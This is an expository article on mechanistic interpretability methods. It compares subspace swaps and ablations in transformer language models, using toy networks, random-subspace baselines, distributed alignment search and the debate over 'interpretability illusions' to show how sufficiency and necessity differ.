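# Necessity and sufficiency of learned subspaces in transformer language models: ablation tests against random subspaces of equal size

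## What it means for a subspace to be sufficient or necessary

Subspace ablation is an experimental method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their answers by examining and altering their internal workings. Researchers use it mainly on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They find a small set of directions in the network's internal state that seems to carry some information, such as a date or a running count. They then delete the part of the state that lies along those directions, measure how much worse the network does at a task, and compare the drop with the one caused by deleting the same number of random directions.

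Deleting the chosen directions tests whether they are necessary, which a more common experiment leaves open. In that experiment, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the contents of the directions from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the directions are sufficient to change the answer. But the model may also hold the same information elsewhere and perform just as well without them.

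*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports both kinds of intervention in a study of how a language model decides where to break a line of text, which depends on how many characters the line already holds. Editing a six-dimensional subspace of the model's internal state was enough to change where it broke lines, which is evidence of sufficiency. The researchers also deleted a set of directions along which the average state varies with the character count. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, which is evidence that the model needs those directions to predict line breaks.

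### The residual stream and its subspaces

A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector representing the token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes an output, and adds it back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. In small models d may be a few hundred, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands. An attention head, the component that moves information between token positions, often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so many heads can share one stream without interfering with each other if they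 write along different directions.

The individual coordinates of the stream are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to compensate, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A model could therefore represent a date along a mixture of hundreds of coordinates just as well as in coordinate 17, so researchers look for subspaces as well as single neurons.

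A k-dimensional subspace is the set of all linear combinations of k fixed directions. These directions are usually written as the columns of a matrix U, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others (an orthonormal basis). For an activation h, the value of the stream on some input, Uᵀh gives the k coordinates of h within the subspace. Multiplying these coordinates by U gives the projection UUᵀh, which is the part of h that lies inside the subspace. The remainder, h − UUᵀh, is at right angles to all k directions.

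For example, suppose d = 3, k = 1, and U contains the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation h = (5, 0, 2) has coordinate 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3 along u. Its projection is 3u = (1.8, 2.4, 0), and the remainder is (3.2, −2.4, 2). Subtracting the projection changes the second number from 0 to −2.4, so deleting a direction is different from switching off a neuron. If U also contained the direction (0, 0, 1), then k would be 2 and the projection would be (1.8, 2.4, 2).

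Researchers choose U in several ways. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained small transformers with a 128-dimensional residual stream to do arithmetic modulo 113. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and kept the eight directions along which those averages varied most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the subspace by gradient descent until swapping its contents produces the predicted answers.

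Another method uses a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from activations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for instance, uses logistic regressions to identify which of eleven languages a maths problem is in. Such a probe can show that the activations contain information about the language, but the model's later layers may not use it. Testing whether they do requires intervening on the activations.

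### Swap, ablation and isolation

The swap, also known as an interchange intervention or activation patching, takes a base input and a source input. The researcher runs the model on both, and in the base run replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace with the corresponding part from the source run:

h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Let the base activation be (5, 0, 2) from above and the source activation be (0, 10, 7), whose coordinate along u is 8. The swap changes the base activation's coordinate along u from 3 to 8 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged, which gives (8, 4, 2). The model then continues from this altered activation. A swap tests whether the subspace is sufficient in the sense that changing it alone, with the rest of the network left in place, changes the output as predicted.

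Ablation uses one input and removes the subspace's contents:

h − UUᵀh

Removing the subspace turns (5, 0, 2) into (3.2, −2.4, 2) and tests necessity, meaning whether the model can still do the task, or do it about as well, without the subspace. *H-Probes* (2026) ran this test on a subspace that its probes had tied to tree structure, and had the model write its answers again with the subspace removed.

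Setting the coordinates to zero has a drawback. Zero is an arbitrary value for a network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and there is no reason to expect that it is a neutral one. If the coordinate along u normally hovers around 4, then zero is an unusual setting in its own right, and later layers may go wrong for that reason alone. Mean ablation therefore puts the average back. With μ for the mean activation over some reference set of inputs, it computes

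h − UUᵀh + UUᵀμ

If the average coordinate is 4, the example becomes (5.6, 0.8, 2). The subspace now carries no information about the input, because its contents are always the same, but it keeps its typical level. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe mean ablation as slightly more principled than zero ablation. Some researchers instead substitute the constant that increases the model's loss the least.

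The isolation test keeps only the projection UUᵀh, so (5, 0, 2) becomes (1.8, 2.4, 0). Like a swap, it tests sufficiency, but it is much stricter because the subspace must supply everything the later layers need from that activation.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how these tests can come apart. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the paper that introduced DAS, describe a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold

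h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), with hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and the source is (1, 1), with hidden values (0.60, 1.28). If we put the source's first input into the base run, the answer ought to flip to "true". Copying neuron h₁ across gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network still answers "false". The value of x₁ actually lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), spread over both neurons. Swapping along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the answer flips as it should.

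Ablating the same direction leaves only the contribution of x₂, which is at most 0.60, so the network answers "false" to everything. The direction is necessary because the network can no longer recognise (1, 1) without it. Isolating the direction leaves only the contribution of x₁, which is at most 1.28, and the network again answers "false" to everything. The direction passes every swap but fails isolation because isolation removes x₂, which a swap leaves in place.

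### Operational and logical necessity

Sufficiency and necessity are independent, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. Suppose a later component works as long as either of two earlier ones, A or B, delivers the right signal. Restoring A in a run where both are corrupted brings the behaviour back, so A is sufficient. Corrupting only A in a clean run does not change the behaviour, because B still delivers the signal, so A is not necessary. If the later component requires both signals, corrupting A breaks the behaviour but restoring A alone does not repair it, so A is necessary but not sufficient. A model that stores a date in two subspaces and can use either one would resemble the first case. Ablating one subspace could leave accuracy unchanged, even though a swap in that subspace might well change the answer, depending on how the later layers combine the copies.

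Experimenters also use "necessary" more loosely than logicians do. In logic, if a subspace is necessary for a task, the task cannot succeed without it, so one correct answer after ablation refutes the claim. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) counts a set of features as necessary if suppressing them degrades the model's reasoning in English or Spanish, and as specific if suppressing random features does not have the same effect. The features are directions in the residual stream identified by a separate network, a sparse autoencoder. The paper states that these terms are operational and do not imply logical necessity.

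Their results show how small an effect can meet the looser definition. The language model Gemma-2-9B correctly answered 177 of 311 mathematics problems in English (56.91%). Suppressing the chosen features lowered accuracy to between 50.16% and 54.02%, depending on which of three feature sets they used, a loss of 9 to 21 correct answers. Suppressing random features lowered it to between 55.09% and 55.52%, a loss of about 4 to 6. The model can still solve most of these problems without the chosen features. The evidence for necessity is the modest extra loss compared with random features, which is only about four problems for the weakest of the three sets.

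A finding that a subspace is sufficient or necessary is specific to the model, layer, token position, task and inputs tested. The layer matters because later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed, and the position matters because attention heads can retrieve the same information from other tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching experiments support no conclusion about behaviour on untested prompts.

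In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran swaps, ablations and isolation tests on the same subspaces, and the results depended on both layer and input. They gave Llama-3.1 70B a few descriptions paired with words, then asked it to name what a new description referred to, such as the moon for "Earth's natural satellite". They derived the subspaces from structure that the activations share across the middle and late layers. The tests gave strong evidence of sufficiency. When the researchers corrupted the new description and restored only the subspace from an intact run, they recovered up to 98% of the lost log-probability of the right word. Isolating the subspace also kept performance close to normal at most layers.

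The ablation results were more mixed. At the layers where it did the most damage, around 44–45 and 77–78, ablation lowered the natural log-probability of the right word by more than 1, cutting its probability to under 37% of its former value. Ablating random subspaces of the same dimension had a much smaller effect. Performance still did not collapse, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has partly redundant routes to the answer. The effect also weakened as the prompt included more worked examples, so the same kind of subspace in the same model can be more necessary with a short prompt than with a long one.

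### Measuring the effects

The standard score for swaps is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it as an average over a distribution of interventions, so it depends on which pairs of inputs the experimenter uses. If every base input were its own source, IIA would equal the model's ordinary accuracy.

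The two-neuron network has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping along (0.94, 0.34) gives the predicted answer for all 16, an IIA of 100%. Swapping neuron h₁ gives it for 15, an IIA of 94%, and the only failure is the pair worked through above. Neuron h₁ is the wrong location, and its 94% is less impressive than it looks, because "false" is the predicted answer for 12 of the 16 pairs and a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

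Ablation results need a similar allowance for guessing. The chance-normalised drop is

(clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance accuracy)

where clean accuracy is the model's accuracy before the ablation. A value of 0 means no harm, and 1 means that the model has fallen to chance. Ablating the direction (0.94, 0.34) takes the two-neuron network from 100% to 75%, which sounds mild. Answering "false" every time also scores 75%, however, so the chance-normalised drop is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1 and the network has lost everything it had beyond guessing.

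The chance-normalised drop in accuracy separates two published results that would both count as necessity. Riemenschneider and Frank ablated the directions that carry the wave-like number codes in their arithmetic models, and accuracy fell by at least 0.961 in every model. Random guessing among 113 numbers is correct less than 1% of the time, so the chance-normalised drop is at least 0.97. For the English mathematics problems of Song and colleagues, where guesses are rarely correct, the normalised drop is between 0.05 and 0.12.

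A large drop in performance does not show that the variable was involved, because removing any k directions may do some damage, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) stresses. An ablation therefore needs a comparison with random subspaces of the same dimension, ablated at the same place in the same way.

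## Swap experiments and why high accuracy shows only sufficiency

Researchers have to find a subspace before they can ablate it, and they often do this by training one to pass swap experiments. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues first applied to small networks trained for a single task. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, under the name Boundless DAS. Both versions select a subspace only for passing swaps, and neither checks whether the model can do without it.

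### How DAS finds a subspace

DAS starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. Wu and colleagues instructed Alpaca to say "yes" only if an item costs between two stated amounts, and then gave it a price. One of their hypotheses was that the model checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers "yes" if both are true. DAS then searches for a subspace that carries the result of one of these checks.

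The researcher next picks a site, meaning a layer and a token position, and a number of dimensions k. Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's layers, at the tokens from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also searched the token just before that digit. The model has not yet read the price at that token, so no subspace there should carry either fact.

Each training example pairs a base input with a source input. Suppose the base input has a range of 3.00 to 8.00 dollars and a price of 2.00, which is too low, so the answer is "no". The source has a range of 2.00 to 7.00 and a price of 9.00, which is too high, so its answer is also "no". But the source price is above its lower bound. If a swap transfers only that fact, the base run treats its price as above the lower bound. The base price is already below the upper bound, so the model should answer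 "yes". A subspace that carried only the source's final answer would fail on this pair, because the answer to both original inputs is "no".

The model's weights stay frozen during training. Gradient descent adjusts only the basis U, to minimise the average over many pairs of

−log P(y* | h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base))

where y* is the answer that the hypothesis predicts and P is the probability that the model gives it after the swap. The columns of U must remain orthonormal. Geiger and colleagues ensure this by training a rotation of the activation space and swapping some of the rotated coordinates. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, instead train an unconstrained matrix and convert it to an orthonormal basis before each swap. For Alpaca, which has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, the rotation is a matrix of 16.8 million numbers. A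 search with that much freedom could fit accidents of the training pairs, so the last step is to measure IIA on pairs that the training did not use.

The original method needs a separate search for each value of k, whereas Boundless DAS learns k along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate has a weight m between 0 and 1, and the swap sets the coordinate to (1 − m) times its base value plus m times its source value. The weights are near 1 inside a learned boundary and near 0 outside it, and a temperature β controls how sharp the boundary is. If the boundary lies at coordinate 10, coordinate 12 has a weight of about 0.12 when β is 1 and practically 0 when β is 0.1. Training gradually lowers β, and for the final evaluation Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1. Their stated objective depends only on the predicted answers, with no term that favours a smaller subspace, so the learned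 k need not be the smallest that works.

Alpaca answered 85% of the price questions correctly, and the best subspaces for the boundary facts reached an IIA of 0.85 or higher. These swaps were about as reliable as the model's ordinary answers, and a swap can seldom be much more reliable than that.

### Two networks in which swaps and ablations disagree

A network with two numbers in its hidden state shows why such a result does not establish necessity. Let y be a bit with value +1 or −1. The network stores it twice, as a = y and b = y, and outputs the sign of 2a + b. Without intervention, 2a + b = 3y, so the output is always correct.

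We now swap a. If the base bit is +1 and the source bit is −1, the sum becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, and the network gives the source's answer. With the bits reversed, the sum is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the network again gives the source's answer. If the two bits agree, the swap changes nothing and the output is still what the hypothesis predicts. The IIA is therefore 100%.

Ablating a leaves 0 + b = y, and accuracy also stays at 100%. Mean ablation gives the same result as zero ablation here, because a averages 0 when the two bits are equally common. The swap succeeds because a has twice the weight of b, so a determines the answer when the two conflict. Ablation does not reduce accuracy because b alone then determines the answer. So a is sufficient to change the answer but not necessary for the network to answer correctly.

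Swapping or ablating the coordinate b alone never changes the answer. After a swap, the sum 2y_base + y_source still has the sign of the base bit. But when a is ablated, b is enough for the network to answer correctly, and when both are ablated, the sum is 0 and accuracy falls to chance. A researcher who tested only b might therefore wrongly conclude that it plays no part in the task.

For the converse, let a and b be two independent bits, each +1 or −1, and let the output be their product ab. Ablating a makes the product 0 for every input. If the network then guesses, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, a chance-normalised drop of 1, so it cannot do the task without a.

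However, swapping a does not reliably produce the source's answer. After the swap, the output is a_source × b_base, while the source's answer was a_source × b_source. These agree only when the two inputs have the same b, which happens in half of all pairs, no more often than chance. For example, with a base of (+1, +1) and a source of (−1, −1), the source's answer is +1, but the swap gives −1.

The swap fails under the hypothesis that a carries the answer. If the hypothesis is instead that a carries the first of two factors, the predicted output is a_source × b_base, and the same swap has an IIA of 100%. Sufficiency is therefore always relative to a stated variable. For the variable "the answer", a is necessary but not sufficient in the product network, and sufficient but not necessary in the network that stores its bit twice. Neither property implies the other, as with Heimersheim and Nanda's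 logic gates.

### The score of an arbitrary subspace

A swap that does nothing can still have a high IIA, because its IIA is the share of pairs whose predicted answer is the one the base run already gave. In the network with two copies, the base and the source have the same bit in half of all pairs, so such a swap scores 50%.

Wu and colleagues estimated this floor by replacing the learned rotation with a random one, which gave about 0.50 for the boundary hypotheses. The floor was about 0.60 for two rival hypotheses, because the answer predicted under them more often matched the original. One rival was that Alpaca calculates the midpoint of the range and checks how far the price is from it, and the other was that it passes the whole range along as a single variable. Both peaked at an IIA of around 0.72, and Wu and colleagues rejected them as inaccurate. If the 0.60 floor is rescaled to 0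 and the model's task accuracy of 0.85 to 1, a score of 0.72 becomes 0.48. Swaps for a rejected hypothesis can thus have a sizeable effect, perhaps because its variable overlaps with one that the model does use.

The floor can also lie well above zero when the experiment counts only changes towards a particular answer. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied prompts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They looked for a subspace that determines which of the two settings the model answers from, and scored how often a swap made it name the painting's colour. These are their results for one run on the language model Qwen2.5-3B, on held-out prompts:

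| Swapped subspace | Share of swaps that gave the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.583 |
| One hand-built direction (difference between the two settings' mean activations) | 0.583 |
| One direction trained with DAS | 0.883 |
| Two dimensions trained with DAS | 0.967 |
| Four dimensions trained with DAS | 1.000 |

The hand-built direction did no better than a random one, though without that control it would have seemed to work in most cases. Steele and colleagues attribute the random direction's score to leakage, meaning that in their set-up a swap along any direction lets some of the painting's colour through. The evidence for the single trained direction is therefore its margin of 0.30 over the random direction, which is 72% of the gap between the random score and a perfect score. Over three runs the trained direction averaged 0.96 and the random one 0.56, a margin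 of 0.40, so the margin in the table is on the low side.

A floor measured in one experiment cannot be reused in another. In another test in the same paper, swaps of random eight-dimensional subspaces succeeded in only 28% to 38% of cases, less than the single random direction in the table, although they replaced more of the state. A single random draw can also be unreliable. When Steele and colleagues added random directions to the activation instead of swapping along them, three draws under the same protocol changed the answer in 2% to 57% of cases. They therefore compared their hand-built direction with 20 random ones, whose results ranged from 16% to 58%. The hand-built direction's result, 48%, fell within that range.

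Yoon and colleagues studied how language models handle questions containing "not". They used DAS to learn one subspace that should change which answer the model prefers within a category. For example, swapping it from "What is the capital of France?" into "What is the capital of Spain?" should move the preference from Madrid to Paris. They learned a second subspace that should change the category of the answer, say from a city to a sport, without favouring any particular member of the new category. Their study compares each learned subspace with five random subspaces of the same dimension on the same pairs. It also includes swaps of the whole residual stream at that site and of everything orthogonal to the learned subspace.

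Swapping random subspaces measures the effect of changing any k directions, and swapping the whole state measures how far the answer moves when every direction changes. If the orthogonal swap also moves the answer, the learned subspace is not the only part of the state that can change it. But all of these tests are swaps, and they can all favour a subspace that is unnecessary. In the network with two copies, everything orthogonal to a is b. Swapping b never changes the answer, and swapping the whole state does no better than swapping a. Both results suggest that a alone determines the answer, and only ablating a shows that the network can use b instead.

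### Different subspaces and algorithms that pass the same swaps

The network with two copies also shows that a perfect IIA does not identify a unique subspace. Take a direction in the plane of a and b at an angle θ from the a-axis, so that θ = 0° is a itself and θ = 90° is b. If the two bits differ, a swap along this direction changes the sum 2a + b to

(cos 2θ + 3 sin 2θ) × y_source

The output matches the source whenever the bracket is positive, which holds for angles between about −9° and 81°. Half of all directions in the plane therefore have an IIA of 100%. The other half have an IIA of 50%, so a direction drawn at random has an average IIA of 75%.

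Directions with equally perfect swap scores can give accuracies of 100%, 50% or 0% after ablation. Ablating a (0°) leaves accuracy at 100%. The 45° direction captures both copies in full, since a and b are always equal, so ablating it leaves nothing and accuracy falls to 50%, the level of guessing. The swap moves the sum furthest at about 36°, where gradient descent would tend to settle if it trained on that sum. There the swap produces a sum of 3.16, slightly more than the 3 from swapping the whole state. Ablating this direction also overshoots, leaving −0.08y, so the network gets every answer wrong.

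More than one algorithm can also pass the same swap test. Wu and colleagues found two descriptions that fit Alpaca equally well. In one, the model represents only whether the price is above the lower bound and handles the upper bound in some unspecified way. In the other, it represents both comparisons. The two are compatible because the second adds detail to the first, but we can't choose between them from the swap scores alone.

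A result from Geiger and colleagues makes it even harder to infer an algorithm from a high score. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for the variable "the first word entails the second". Closer analysis showed that this subspace could be split into separate representations of the two words. Swapping it therefore transferred both words, and the later layers could compute the relation from them. A subspace can thus score 100% for a variable that the network has not yet computed at that site.

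A second network took four items and judged whether the first two and the last two were either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. DAS again reached an IIA of 100%, for the variables "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal", so the swap scores did not distinguish this network from the first. But this time the representations could not be split into the individual items, which is better evidence that the network had computed the two comparisons.

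The result of a swap also depends on which output researchers choose to measure. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule under which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the person it names. Swapping the first changed the reported colour in every case but never changed the person. Swapping the second changed the person in every case and the reported colour in 32%. Either could be called "the colour subspace", but swapping the first does not affect the model's reasoning about the colour. The two effects were less separate in a second model, Falcon3-3B, where the subspace trained on reported colours also changed the person in 49% of cases.

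Steele and colleagues cite a more general warning from Sutter and colleagues (2025). If an alignment may use any function to translate between activations and variables, every network aligns with every algorithm, so finding an alignment is uninformative. When each input produces a different activation, an unrestricted function could recover the input from the activation, run the hypothesised algorithm itself, and substitute an activation that leads to the desired answer. The researcher would then credit the network with a computation that the function performed.

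DAS allows only linear subspaces, which rules out that construction, but more than one subspace can still pass, as the two-copy network shows. Steele and colleagues therefore also tested their subspaces on types of prompt not used in training. For example, they trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one type, such as hypotheticals ("If things were different..."), and applied it unchanged to the others, such as beliefs and statements about the past. On Qwen2.5-3B it worked in 81% to 85% of cases. This makes it less likely that training found a subspace that suited only one set of prompts. It is still evidence only of sufficiency, because a model could have a general-purpose subspace and a backup for it.

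### Failed searches

A low IIA is as easy to over-interpret as a high one. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on sequences of equations such as "ab = c", in which the letters stand for elements of an algebraic group and their meanings change between sequences. They hypothesised that the model answers a new question by collecting the letters that belong to the same group (the closure set) and eliminating those that the earlier equations rule out. They trained one subspace for each of these two operations, at the output of the last attention layer.

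With 16 dimensions each, the closure subspace reached an IIA of 99.9%, but the elimination subspace reached only about 75%, even after extended training. Todd and colleagues found that 99.9% of the failures involved the group's identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as multiplying by 1 does. Once they excluded those sequences from training, the elimination subspace quickly became almost perfect. This suggests that the 75% figure doesn't mean that the model only loosely follows the elimination rule, or that 16 dimensions are too few.

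The model seems to answer identity questions by a separate mechanism, and the paper has independent evidence for this. The 75% score was therefore an average over cases where the hypothesis holds almost perfectly and cases where it does not apply. However, the near-perfect score covers only the questions that remained after the researchers had looked at the failures. The choice of site also made a large difference. One step earlier, at the input to the last attention layer, a closure subspace gave only about 70%, and at most other sites training produced no subspace with a meaningful effect. A researcher who had searched only those sites could easily have concluded that the model does not represent the closure set.

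Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, searched for a subspace that controls the carry in multi-digit addition, and the search failed almost completely. The model was Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tested after supervised fine-tuning and again after the full post-training. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt could read the carry into a column with 71% and 74% accuracy respectively, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then used Boundless DAS to train a subspace, with the aim that swapping it would make the model continue as if the carry had changed.

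On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer in one pair (1.6%) for the earlier stage and eight pairs (12.5%) for the later one. A swap counted as correct only if one digit changed in the right way and all the others stayed the same. A swap with no effect would score close to zero under this rule, so these figures are not comparable with an IIA on a yes-or-no task. Dalton also replaced the entire activation at layer 27 for the eight tokens before the relevant column's calculation, and this never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

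The failure of the whole-state swap suggests that poor training of the subspace is not the only problem, at least at those tokens and that layer. The model might spread the carry over many tokens, encode it in a non-linear way, or add numbers without the carries used in the school method. Dalton notes that the results cannot distinguish such explanations from a poor choice of site or a search that got stuck. Wu and colleagues make the same point about DAS in general. Because gradient descent can settle on a poor solution, they ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best result.

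A failed swap also does not show that the tested directions are unnecessary. In the product network, swapping *a* produces the source's answer no more often than the 50% expected by chance, but the network cannot do its task when *a* is removed.

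## Tests of whether a swap effect belongs to the network or to the training

A subspace can be sufficient to change the answer even if the network does not normally use that subspace to answer. DAS selects directions for their effect on the output, and some directions have a large effect only when someone swaps them.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how a swap can work through a route the network does not ordinarily use. A swap along a direction changes the answer only if the two inputs have different values along it and the later layers respond to the change. A disconnected direction varies with the input, but changing it never affects the output. A dormant direction could affect the output, but it hardly varies between inputs. A direction halfway between the two varies with the input and can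 affect the output, so a swap along it can change the answer.

Their toy network takes a number x, stores it as the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Here h₃ carries the number, h₁ is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is dormant because it is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's output. Swapping h₃ would give the same output, but here h₃ still holds 1. The output changed because the swap used the difference in h₁ to set h₂ to 2, a value h₂ never has on any input.

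Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, and it should supply the missing last word, "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it in order to pick the other name. It had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. (An MLP is the part of each layer that processes every token position separately.)

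They nevertheless trained one DAS direction in the hidden activations of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each swap copied the position information from the same sentence with the two names in the opposite order, which should make the model answer "John". The table gives the average decrease in the model's log-odds preference for "Mary" and the share of swaps that flipped the answer. A decrease of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

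| Swapped part | Decrease in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Entire hidden activation of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Trained MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction without the part that the name-reading heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

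A matrix converts the 3,072 numbers in the MLP's hidden activation into the 768 that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later. The trained direction lay partly in those dimensions, and most of its effect disappeared when the researchers removed that part. Swapping the entire activation even slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name.

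The test sentences used different names and templates from the training sentences, so overfitting does not explain this result. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in its activations that, when swapped, had an even stronger effect on the model's behaviour. A random MLP has learned nothing about the positions of names, but its activations still vary with the input and the later layers still respond to its output. A swap can combine these two properties to change the model's behaviour.

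The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. Removing the part of it that doesn't influence the three main name-reading heads barely changed its effect. It was similar (cosine 0.78) to the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names. Makelov and colleagues conclude that it does represent the position of the name. They therefore object to treating a successful swap as enough evidence by itself. The swap in the MLP changed the output, so the direction there has some causal effect, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 normally passes the position through that MLP.

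### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue mainly that a good direction can fail the test for a disconnected part. They apply the test to h₃ in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues themselves treat as the true carrier of x. Moving the hidden state along (0, −0.4, 0.8) does not change the output 2h₂ + h₃, and h₃ lies partly in that direction. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap using only the remainder has 20% of the original effect, so the output becomes 1.8 when it should be 5.

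This result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, would make the discrepancy larger, but working through the swap gives the opposite result. Swapping along the rescaled direction changes the hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, which is the full effect. The supposedly illusory direction leaves a remainder along the same line, so it also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling it keeps 40%, more than h₃ does. The test therefore cannot single out the illusory direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling. This supports the reply's conclusion but not its claim about rescaling. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, where 768 dimensions remain after removing the disconnected ones.

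Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that the inputs and earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and that there is no reason to expect these to exclude directions that later layers ignore. They add that the choice of axes is arbitrary. If we rotate the toy network's hidden layer, the "illusory" direction becomes an axis that carries x just as h₃ did, so the network has two equally good descriptions. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network but reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream, which are separate components.

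The two groups also disagree about the experiments. Wu and colleagues reproduced the GPT-2 results, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Because the model answers more than 90% of these prompts correctly, they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They also criticise the use of log odds, because an intervention can remove about half of the model's preference for the right name without changing its answer, for example by lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025.

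That example has little to do with how GPT-2 behaved here, because the model favored the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. A 46.7% decrease lowers those odds to about 6 to 1, a sizeable shift for one component. Makelov and colleagues note that several components often contribute to an answer, and that three with this effect would reliably change it. Still, a researcher who looked only at IIA would not have accepted the MLP direction.

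Makelov and colleagues found more successful swaps in a second experiment on factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model. They trained directions in the MLPs that could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and swapping the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect. But Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. It may only make the model give that one answer, and it would probably fail on other facts.

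Neither experiment therefore produced an illusory direction with both a high success rate and good results on new examples. The GPT-2 small direction rarely flipped the answer, although it worked on new sentences. The GPT2-XL directions did flip the answer, but there were no new examples to test them on. Wu and colleagues would treat even a convincing example as evidence of "latent causal structure". That reasonably describes what a swap reveals, but a structure that becomes active only during a swap does not explain the model's ordinary answers.

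### Whole-state patching as a reference

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measure how much of a swap's effect the network itself produces. They compare each learned swap with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at the same site from the source run. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect cannot come from a training objective. If swapping a learned part of the activation changes the output more than swapping the whole activation does, they call the difference the excess.

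The reference is known exactly at two kinds of site. If we copy the source run's activations at every token position of a layer, or its final activation, from which the model computes its answer, the rest of the run, including the output, must be the same as in the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the resulting change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, and call it the total effect T.

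Copying part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying all of it. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the log odds, meaning how fast they rise as we move the activation in each direction. For a small change, copying the whole activation raises the log odds by approximately w · Δ. If we split Δ into a part inside a subspace and a remainder at right angles to it, their effects add up to w · Δ. Copying only the part inside the subspace therefore raises the log odds more than copying the whole activation exactly when copying the remainder would lower them. This first-order result ignores any curvature in how the output responds.

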